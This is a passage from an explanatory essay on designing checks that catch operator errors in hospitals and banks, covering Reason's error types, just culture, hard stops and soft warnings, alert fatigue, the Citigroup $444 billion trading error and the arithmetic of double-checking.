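# Designing AI deployments that catch operator errors instead of blaming individuals

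## Human error, just culture and four ways of checking work

Hospitals, banks and other organisations that depend on accurate work use checks to catch errors before they cause harm. A check may be a software limit, a colleague's review or, more recently, an AI system reviewing a person's work or a person reviewing an AI's. For example, a doctor might mean to order 0.5 milligrams of a drug but type 5. If the ordering software's maximum dose for that drug is 4 milligrams, it blocks the order and the doctor retypes it. If someone set the maximum at 10 because a few patients need that much, the order goes through. A pharmacist with forty orders waiting sees that the system has accepted it and releases the drug, and a nurse gives the patient ten times the intended dose.

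The operator is the person doing or approving the work when the error happens. Here that is the doctor at the keyboard, then the pharmacist, then the nurse. In a bank it might be a payments clerk or a trader. If an AI system drafts the order and a doctor accepts a wrong dose, the doctor is still the operator, because approving counts as much as doing.

### Types of error

The psychologist James Reason sorted errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out incorrectly. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) gives the example of a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets to give a dose on time. In a mistake, the person acts as planned but the plan is wrong. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a rule-based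 mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that such patients need an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake.

Unlike errors, violations are deliberate departures from procedure. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes them as usually well-meaning, because people cut corners to get the job done, often when the equipment or task is poorly suited to it. It also warns that people often misread a mistake caused by poor training as a violation, which does harm if the person is then disciplined.

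The type of error affects which checks might catch it. A slip differs from what the operator intended, so a doctor who rereads an order may well notice a missing decimal point. Rereading does little to catch a mistake, because the doctor intended the order as written, so someone with different knowledge has to check it. A Flight Safety Foundation article quotes Reason as saying that mistakes are "much harder to detect" than slips and can pass unnoticed for long periods.

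Training helps with mistakes but does much less for slips, which happen in practised work done without concentrating. Reason attributed about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to a strong habit taking over. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker; a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck and six people died. Nurses interviewed for *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* described similar slips. One gave co-codamol to a patient whose prescription had just changed to codeine, because the patient had been on co-codamol since admission. Of the errors the researchers could classify, sixteen were slips or lapses, five were mistakes and one was a violation. Interviews probably undercount mistakes and violations, since people may never learn of their mistakes and keep violations to themselves.

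### The person and the system

A hospital can respond to a wrong dose in two ways. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, called them the person approach and the system approach. Managers who take the person approach blame the doctor for being careless, and respond with a poster, another procedure, retraining or perhaps discipline. Those who take the system approach expect that doctors will sometimes type 5 instead of 0.5, and ask why the hospital's defences didn't stop the error.

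Reason acknowledged that blame is emotionally satisfying, that it suits managers to separate one person's act from the institution's responsibility, and that blaming individuals was legally convenient, at least in Britain. But he objected that the same circumstances provoke the same errors in different people, so punishing one person doesn't prevent the next from making the same error. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) made the same argument to American hospitals. Reason's 2008 chapter cites some evidence from British railways, where studies found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases where drivers passed a signal at danger. That pattern suggests hard-to-see signals more than error-prone drivers.

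Reason divided the causes of accidents along similar lines. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system, as when the doctor types 5, and its effect is usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing or procedure that exists before the error and makes it likely or harmful, such as the 10-milligram maximum or the pharmacy's queue of forty orders. Whoever set the maximum may have made a sensible decision. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of Reason's models, report that he stopped writing of "latent errors" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a decision can create such a weakness without being an error. The distinction is useful in practice because latent conditions can be found before an error occurs. Nobody can predict which doctor will mistype an order or when,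 but a pharmacist can check the list of maximum doses in advance.

Investigators can put too much weight on causes remote in time and place from the accident, and by 1997 Reason himself thought this might be happening. Larouzee and Le Coze also quote later critics who saw inquiries turn into a hunt for "latent offenders" in cases where ordinary human error may have been the main factor. In healthcare, however, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees the opposite fault. In *Safety-III* (2026), she argues that most safety work since 1999 has still concentrated on doctors and nurses, who have limited control over how a hospital runs. She cites a 2014 US government report that traced the significant improvements to changes in the wider system, such as payment, incentives and the sharing of information.

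### The Swiss cheese model

Reason's best-known picture of the system approach is a row of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a defence, and its holes are weaknesses that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when holes in all the slices line up. In the invented case, the slices are the dose limit, the pharmacist and the nurse. One evening in 1987, Wreathall drew the first version as overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the cheese a few years later.

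For anyone designing checks, the main weakness of the picture is that the slices look independent of one another. Larouzee and Le Coze quote Leveson's objection of 2011 that "independence of the barriers is assumed", and some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that the software misses one wrong dose in ten, and that the pharmacist, working alone, also misses one in ten. If they fail independently, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, or once in a hundred. The general rule is

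P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(pharmacist misses, given that the software missed).

Dependence is how much more likely a second checker is to miss an error because the first one missed it. If the software misses 10% of wrong doses and the pharmacist independently misses 10% of those, 1% reach the nurse (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the pharmacist instead relaxes on seeing an accepted order and misses half of the errors that the software let through, 5% reach the nurse (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05), which is five times as many.

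Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends Reason's model. He grants that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but denies that this is a fault in the model. He argues that major accidents are rarely coincidences. In his view, they happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and a few organisational causes may explain why. This seems to be the right reading of Reason, whose 1997 book has a fuller diagram that traces the holes back to conditions in the workplace and the organisation. But most people know the simplified diagram from the BMJ, which leaves those causes out.

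Even specialists disagree about how to read the Swiss cheese model. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, most of them working in healthcare quality, who said they knew the model well. Only 31 per cent recognised an active error as one of the holes. Asked how to make the system safer, 89 per cent would plug a hole and 32 per cent would add a slice, though both answers fit the model. The respondents were volunteers, and Perneger suspected that the keenest and best informed were over-represented, so the wider profession may do worse. Reason said that no experiment could refute the model and that he had never meant it as a scientific model of that kind. A hospital cannot use it to work out how much a second check is worth and has to measure that instead.

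### Just culture

In a just culture, an organisation responds to an honest mistake by fixing the system and supporting the person, and reserves sanctions for recklessness. Much of the early thinking came from aviation. Reason tied the idea to reporting. He argued that people admit errors and near misses (errors caught or reversed before they caused harm) only if they trust what happens next, which requires a shared understanding of where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy acts. The magazine Flight Safety Australia credits Reason with the idea, but his own reference for it in 2000 was a 1999 report on aircraft maintenance errors by David Marx, published with the US Federal Aviation Administration. He also cited Marx for the finding that some 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, later shifted attention from where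 the line falls to who draws it. A just culture differs from a no-blame policy, under which a doctor who mistypes a dose and a doctor who prescribes while drunk would get the same treatment. In a just culture, the hospital would review the dose limit after the typing error and discipline the drunk doctor. Various tests exist for sorting the harder cases in between.

### Four checking arrangements

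In the oldest automated arrangement, software checks a person's work. It compares the operator's entry with rules that somebody wrote in advance, then accepts the entry, warns the operator or blocks the entry. A hard stop is a block that the operator cannot override, so whoever wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier, decides whether the entry is stopped. A soft warning leaves that decision to the operator, who can dismiss the alert and proceed. Operators who have seen mostly irrelevant alerts tend to do so, a habit called alert fatigue.

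Automating a check can also remove the last person able to stop the action. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about a hypothetical insulin infusion in intensive care. In the manual version, the nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, including details of the patient's identity, the prescription and the syringe, then programs the pump and presses the button. In the automated version, the system uses barcodes to do the matching. If everything matches, the pump programs itself, selects its hard and soft limits and prepares to infuse without a final human confirmation. The system calls the nurse only if something in the records, such as a steroid prescription, suggests that the standard protocol will not work.

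A person checking a colleague receives the finished work, often with the colleague's answer, and either signs it or queries it. In principle, the checker can stop the action by refusing to sign, but a junior nurse may hesitate to refuse a senior doctor. How much a check catches depends heavily on whether the checker has seen the first answer. In an independent check the checker has not seen it, as when a nurse calculates the dose from the prescription and the patient's weight. A nurse who is asked "that's 5 milligrams, agreed?" is making a primed check. Even independent checks can miss an error, since two nurses who work separately from the same faulty dosing table will both make it.

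An AI reviewer checks work done by a person or another AI, using surrounding material such as the patient's notes. It returns a flag, a score, a suggested correction or nothing at all. Because it learns patterns from data instead of applying written limits, it might flag 5 milligrams as odd for a particular patient even though the maximum is 10. The organisation decides whether a flag merely advises the operator or holds the order until a person releases it. If the AI returns nothing, the operator cannot tell whether it assessed the order correctly or missed a problem. Flags can also be wrong. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), a white paper from Britain's professional body for ergonomists, describes a widely used sepsis prediction model that was significantly less accurate in outside testing than in its original validation and raised many false alerts.

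In the fourth arrangement, a person checks the AI's work. The AI drafts a diagnosis, order or message, and the person accepts, rejects or revises it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer and "final filter". The clinician has the formal power to stop the action, but often has little insight into how the AI reached its answer. AHRQ notes that the arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Sometimes there is no draft to approve. In the most advanced version of the insulin scenario, the pump measures blood sugar continuously and adjusts the infusion rate by itself within preset limits. The nurse can only watch and step in, while the limits act as a software check on the AI.

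### Relying on automation

Automation bias and automation complacency both weaken a person's review of automated work. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over other evidence. AHRQ associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workload. It also notes that hospitals often adopt AI tools to reduce workload, but clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. A reviewer who has seen no errors for a month has less and less day-to-day reason to check closely.

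The resulting errors take two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the pharmacist does not query an order for 5 milligrams because the software accepted it. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when a doctor approves an AI's draft order for 5 milligrams although the patient's chart indicates 0.5. HSE uses "omission" and "commission" more broadly, for leaving out a step and for doing the wrong thing, whether or not automation is involved.

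## Automatic blocks and warnings

An automatic check runs after the operator submits an entry and before the entry takes effect. When the doctor types 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, the ordering software reads the dose and any other details it needs, such as the drug and the patient's weight, then compares the dose with the limit for that drug. A dose under the limit goes through, usually with no sign of the check. Many systems combine a soft warning with a hard stop. With a soft limit of 2 milligrams and a hard limit of 4, the software would warn the doctor about an order for 3 milligrams and block an order for 5.

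Other checks compare the entry with a prediction instead of a written limit. Liang (2025) describes SmartAlert, a hospital system that predicts whether a repeat blood test will give much the same result as the last one, so that doctors can skip tests that are unlikely to help. A model like this typically produces a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off at which the alert appears. A lower cut-off catches more needless tests but also interrupts more doctors who had a good reason to order the test.

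Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital group, has tried a compromise called a "nearly hard stop". The software blocks the order unless the clinician certifies that the patient needs it. The hospital deliberately makes certifying inconvenient. It might require a phone call to the pharmacy, whereas an operator can dismiss a soft warning with one click.

Some designs remove the need for an alert. If the order form offers only 0.5 and 1 milligram, the doctor cannot enter 5 by mistake. Many hospitals use feeding-tube syringes with a connector that does not fit an intravenous line, so a nurse cannot inject liquid feed into a vein. These designs don't interrupt anyone, but as with hard stops, staff have to find another way to order an unusual dose when a patient needs one.

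### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Hard blocks and soft warnings each caught part of an error that a trader at Citigroup's London trading business made on 2 May 2022. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute.

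A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. A spreadsheet add-in for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system. The system had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

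The trader did check the entry. The field they looked at normally shows the value of the basket, but a price feed had failed, so the system used a price of minus 1. It multiplied 58 million units by minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected with a minus sign in front. Rereading often catches a slip, but here the missing price made the wrong entry look right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

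At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warning messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks and soft warnings were in the same list. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. One soft warning was meant to catch this kind of error by flagging any basket worth more than $100 million. But it also relied on the missing price data, so the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("Wave notional" was the system's term for a basket's total value). According to the PRA, this message was at the bottom of the list.

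The hard blocks applied to each share order in the basket and cancelled any above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages, presumably because some orders broke both limits. A second pop-up then showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The orders went to an algorithm that sells shares in small slices through the day, so they did not all reach the market at once.

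The FCA's figures, rounded here, show how far the orders got:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system began selling, then suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $25 billion |

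Citigroup also had staff watching orders as they ran. Within six seconds the trading system issued 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate them. Staff on that desk were calling around the firm and reading newswires to find out why European markets were falling. A second monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

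By then the trader had found the error. At 09:07, while checking a junior colleague's booking in another system, they saw a large and fast-growing position against European shares that should not have been there. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 09:10. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

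The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA (2024) singled out the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion, but the firm had not extended it to London. Another hard block, on orders that were large compared with a share's usual daily trading, would also have stopped the whole basket, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that took a different route to market. A third control suspended sales when a share's price moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. Somebody could have found all of these latent conditions by reading the list of limits. The PRA said it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

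The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed". It mixed hard and soft messages, showed only 18 lines and let traders override every soft warning without reading further. In the FCA's view, a well-designed pop-up gets a trader to pause and review the order. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that traders may even have learned to click through, since they could dismiss the window with one click but had to scroll a lot to read it.

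I doubt layout was the whole problem, though.

The second pop-up was short and showed the total, but the trader still clicked OK on $196 billion. A clearer warning might have worked, though this is a reason not to rely on a warning to stop an error of this size.

Within eleven days, Citigroup had added a $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit for each share order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%. The new basket limit is still about 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. If another trader enters $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket limit will not stop the error, and the $100 million soft warning will matter a lot.

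### Why most alerts are false

The 711 messages at Citigroup concerned a real error, but operators usually face a stream of warnings about correct entries. This happens even with a good detector, because errors are rare.

Suppose that doctors enter 10,000 orders and 50 contain an error. A detector catches 90% of the errors (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the correct orders (its false-alarm rate). Then:

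True alerts = 50 × 0.90 = 45

False alerts = 9,950 × 0.05 = 497.5, or about 498

Share of alerts that are real = 45 / (45 + 497.5) = 8.3%

So a doctor who sees an alert from this detector has about a one in twelve chance of having made an error. If p is the share of orders with an error, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

Share of alerts that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

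Improving the detector's sensitivity barely helps, because nearly all of the alerts come from the 9,950 correct orders. Even if it caught all 50 errors, only 9% of its alerts would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate alone, from 5% to 0.5%, would raise that share to 47%.

When an error is rarer, a larger share of the alerts for it are false. Columbia University's summary of its patient safety research, *Our Impact*, reports that 58 in every 100,000 orders at one large medical centre were for the wrong patient. With the same detector, about 1% of alerts for that error would be real.

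The accuracy of alerts varies widely among working systems. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a prescription checker whose alerts were correct between 14% and 57% of the time, depending on the data. Its designers accepted many false alerts to miss fewer errors, and sent the alerts to pharmacists, who pass on the ones that matter. In earlier work on another checker, PharmaCheck, this kind of filtering raised the share of correct alerts from 20% to 71%. Doctors see fewer false alerts this way, but pharmacists have to read all the alerts and can tire of them too.

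### Override rates and alert fatigue

Clinicians dismiss most warnings that two drugs may harm a patient when taken together. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a smaller review of 16 studies, found a rate of 90%.

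These rates do not by themselves show carelessness. In the worked example, a doctor who dismissed 92% of the alerts could have been right every time. The important figure is how often people dismiss alerts they should have heeded, and the evidence on that is poor. O'Sullivan and colleagues found estimates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2% to more than 90%. They also found no standard definition of alert fatigue, and the reasons clinicians gave for overriding, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about whether they had considered the alert.

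Alert fatigue causes harm when people stop distinguishing true alerts from false ones. If a doctor dismisses nine in ten alerts without reading them, they act on an average of only 4.5 of the 45 true alerts. A detector that flags 90% of errors then prevents only 9% of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become automatic, causing clinicians to miss those that could have prevented harm.

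People seem to pay less attention to alerts when they receive more of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-reports and looked at a single period, and busy shifts might have caused both the alerts and the inattention. Poor software can also multiply alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that during testing of an AI reviewer for Kenyan clinics, dismissing one red alert could trigger another.

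It is less clear whether interaction alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The data are consistent with either a useful reduction or a moderate increase in those interactions.

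Other kinds of alert appear to work better. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of alerts, including checks on doses and laboratory results, and almost all reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. The review described the single study of dosing for kidney patients as especially convincing, perhaps because clinicians already take that risk seriously. But it also reported that surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics, so the change in prescribing may have harmed patients.

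### Trials of stronger checks

A warning works better if the operator has to do something that requires attention. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested this on orders for the wrong patient. Staff rarely report such errors, so to count them the researchers used software to look for cases where a clinician placed an order, soon cancelled it and then placed the same order for someone else. Of the 223 cases they followed up, 170 were real wrong-patient orders.

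They then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. The third had no extra check. Compared with no check, clicking reduced the odds of a cancelled-and-moved order by 16% and typing reduced them by 40%. Clinicians can click without reading, but they have to look at the initials to type them. The measure includes only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, so it is evidence that unnoticed errors also fell only if the two kinds rise and fall together.

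*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that the typing required by Adelman's version added 6.6 seconds to each session. If each session contained one order and the error rate were 58 in 100,000, the check would add 183 hours over 100,000 sessions and prevent about 23 errors, or roughly eight hours of clinicians' time per error prevented. That time may be justified for dangerous drugs but not for routine blood tests. The emergency department in the 2016 project introduced a similar check and recorded 35% fewer of these near misses over eight weeks, though without a randomised comparison.

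Some changes reduce the same error without taking any of the clinician's time. Hospitals often give newborns temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson, which are easy to confuse on a list. According to Columbia University, when one newborn intensive care unit switched to names built from the mother's, such as Wendysgirl Jackson, the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. Photographs may also help. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered more than 2.5 million orders, found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, and patients without one may differ in other ways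 that affect the odds of an error, such as having arrived in an emergency.

Bar-code checks come later, when the nurse gives the drug. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software compares them with the order. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) reports on 14,041 doses observed at one hospital as it introduced the system. Not counting doses given early or late, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses on units without bar codes and 6.8% on units with them. The rate of errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Mistakes in copying out prescriptions fell from 6.1% to zero because the new system took over the copying. The study compared units before and after the change, so other improvements in the same period may account for part of the difference. A nurse can scan everything correctly and still give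 the wrong dose if the doctor's order was wrong.

The clearest evidence on the downsides of blocking comes from Penn Medicine's trial of the nearly hard stop. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause bleeding when a patient also takes a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors kept prescribing them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a new alert that blocked the second drug. Doctors could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by recording that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

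The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the alert or to the usual phone call. Clinicians did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% of conflicts in the control group, where the software logged the same conflicts without showing an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, perhaps because clinicians were getting used to even this alert.

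The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early. One patient had waited a day for warfarin and another three days, a third had waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient had not received the antibiotic preventively. None of them came to harm as a result. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because its members were so sure the alert would work that they did not want to withhold it from the control group.

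Strom and Schinnar did not claim to know whether the alert did more good than harm. The trial counted changed orders, and nobody had worked out how many bleeds those changes prevented. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. The article's example is an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

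### Using AI to filter alerts

Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue without AI by switching off the alerts that matter least. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, from the American nursing leaders' organisation AONL, describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, where staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software warned only about those. The Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports that Valley Children's Healthcare in California cut its alerts by 52% and that the remaining alerts were nearly three times as informative. Some of the earlier alerts had gone to the wrong person or appeared at the wrong moment.

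Machine learning can help find which alerts to cut. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model on two years of records to predict when users would dismiss an alert, then used the patient characteristics that drove the predictions to suggest better rules, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). For example, if doctors always dismiss a warning for a certain kind of patient, the hospital can add an exception, which people can read and question before it takes effect.

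A model can also hide alerts directly. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* summarises a study at one medical centre that estimated a 54% cut in alert volume. But if the model learns from past dismissals, and tired doctors dismissed some correct alerts, it will learn to hide similar ones. Doctors would then have no chance to notice the error. A hospital can test for this by having pharmacists review a sample of the hidden alerts.

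Other systems generate their own alerts by looking for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* gives results for one such product, MedAware. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, it produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and its alerts were about five times more clinically relevant. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have raised 68% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers checked a sample of MedAware's alerts against patients' charts and judged about 80% clinically valid. This is far better than the 8% in the worked example, but it does not show how many errors the software missed, which would require checking the prescriptions it did not flag.

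There is still little evidence on how alert filters affect patients. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that systems that learn from individual doctors' responses to alerts have been shown only to be feasible at single sites. A filter that works in one hospital may hide the wrong alerts in another that treats different patients.

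### Checking a payee's name

Banks face a similar choice when a payments clerk enters the wrong account number. Until 2020, British banks generally sent a transfer to whatever account matched the sort code and account number, and ignored the name. Under Confirmation of Payee, the payer's bank now sends the name and account details to the recipient's bank before the payment goes out. The recipient's bank checks the name against the account and reports a match, a close match or no match. For a close match, the payer sees the account holder's name and can correct the entry. If there is no match, the payer gets a warning without the name, because showing it would let anyone look up who owns an account.

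The payer can still go ahead, so this is a soft warning. A hard stop would block many genuine payments, because people change their names and companies trade under names other than those on their accounts. Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check on transfers in euros. Businesses can opt out when they submit many payments together. This speeds up large payment runs but removes the check from some of the work where a clerk is least likely to look at each payee.

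The check catches only mismatches between the name and the account. If the clerk picks the wrong supplier from a saved list, the name and number match, and the bank reports no problem. The check also doesn't cover the amount. If a clerk pays the right supplier £50,000 instead of £5,000, catching the error requires a payment limit or a colleague who knows what the invoice was for.

### When to block, warn or stay silent

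A hard stop makes sense when the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes. Let q be the chance that a flagged entry is wrong, L the harm if a wrong entry goes through and D the harm from blocking a correct one. Blocking is worthwhile, compared with letting everything through, if

q × L > (1 − q) × D.

With the detector in the worked example, q is about 8%, so letting an error through would have to be at least eleven times as harmful as blocking a correct order to justify a block. Blocking a $444 billion basket is easily justified, because almost no such order is genuine and a trader who needs one can wait for approval. The warfarin alert is a harder case, because some patients needed both drugs and a delay could be dangerous.

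If a hard stop has exceptions, someone who can judge them must be available to override it quickly at any hour it might be triggered. The designer also has to decide what happens when data is missing. Citigroup's soft warning could not calculate the value of the basket, and the trader could override it like any other. It would be safer to hold a large trade until the price feed returns, but holding an order for an urgent drug might do more harm than the error, so a warning that lists what the software could not check is probably better there.

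A soft warning suits cases where the operator may have information the software lacks, such as whether a patient has tolerated a drug before or a supplier has changed its name. It should appear while the operator can still change the entry, and give the specific reason for doubt. "You entered 5 mg; the usual dose is 0.5 mg" is more useful than "Dose exceeds limit". If the operator gets many warnings at once, the most serious should come first and require a separate response. Asking the operator to retype the amount is worth the extra seconds when the likely harm is greater.

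If an alert is rarely right, or the operator can do nothing about it, it is better not to interrupt them. The organisation can instead show the information on the screen, send it to a pharmacist or record it for later review. Other people will then have to catch some of the errors. Before switching off an alert, a hospital can run it in the background for a few weeks and check how many of the errors it flagged reached a patient.

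## A second person checking the first

A second person can catch errors that software has no rule for. A pharmacist may know that a patient stopped taking a drug last week, and a colleague may know that a supplier has never sent an invoice that large. Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a drug before one of them gives it, and banks require one employee to approve a payment that another has entered. A second check helps less the more often the second person misses the same errors as the first.

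### The arithmetic of two checkers

If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, one error in 100 gets past both. Dependence between the checkers raises that number, and the nuclear industry has formulas for estimating by how much. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator, sets out these formulas as part of a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). In the table, the first checker misses 10 of 100 errors, and N is the share the second checker would miss without influence from the first.

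| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate | Miss rate if N = 10% | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

Each formula raises the second checker's miss rate above N by a fraction of the gap between N and 100%. That fraction is 5% for low dependence, about 15% for moderate dependence and half for high dependence. With complete dependence, the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

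If the formulas are roughly right, a more careful checker helps much less than a more independent one. Under high dependence, a checker who would miss only 1% of errors alone still misses 50.5% of the first person's errors. Replacing the checker who would miss 10% alone with this one reduces the errors left from 5.5 to about 5. Keeping the original checker and lowering the dependence from high to low reduces them to 1.5.

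The percentages come from judgement more than measurement. Swain and Guttmann wrote that they made "no apology" for relying on their own expertise where data were missing. They first tried steps of roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, but dropped them because the jump from zero to low dependence seemed too large. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that THERP does not cover the range of dependence consistently. There is a wide gap between high and complete dependence, which Swain and Guttmann left because values in between would change the result little. In the table, the number of errors could rise from 5.5 to 10 at most. They also advised analysts to use real data wherever they had any, and to choose the higher level of dependence when in doubt.

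According to the handbook, dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. Two nurses from the same ward who read the same chart at the same drug trolley meet most of these conditions. Swain and Guttmann called full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They left out negative dependence, as when a rival checks harder in the hope of finding an error, because staff in nuclear plants usually cooperate.

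### Double-checking in a children's hospital

The most detailed evidence on how nurses double-check comes from a children's hospital in Sydney. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared these records with the patients' charts to find errors.

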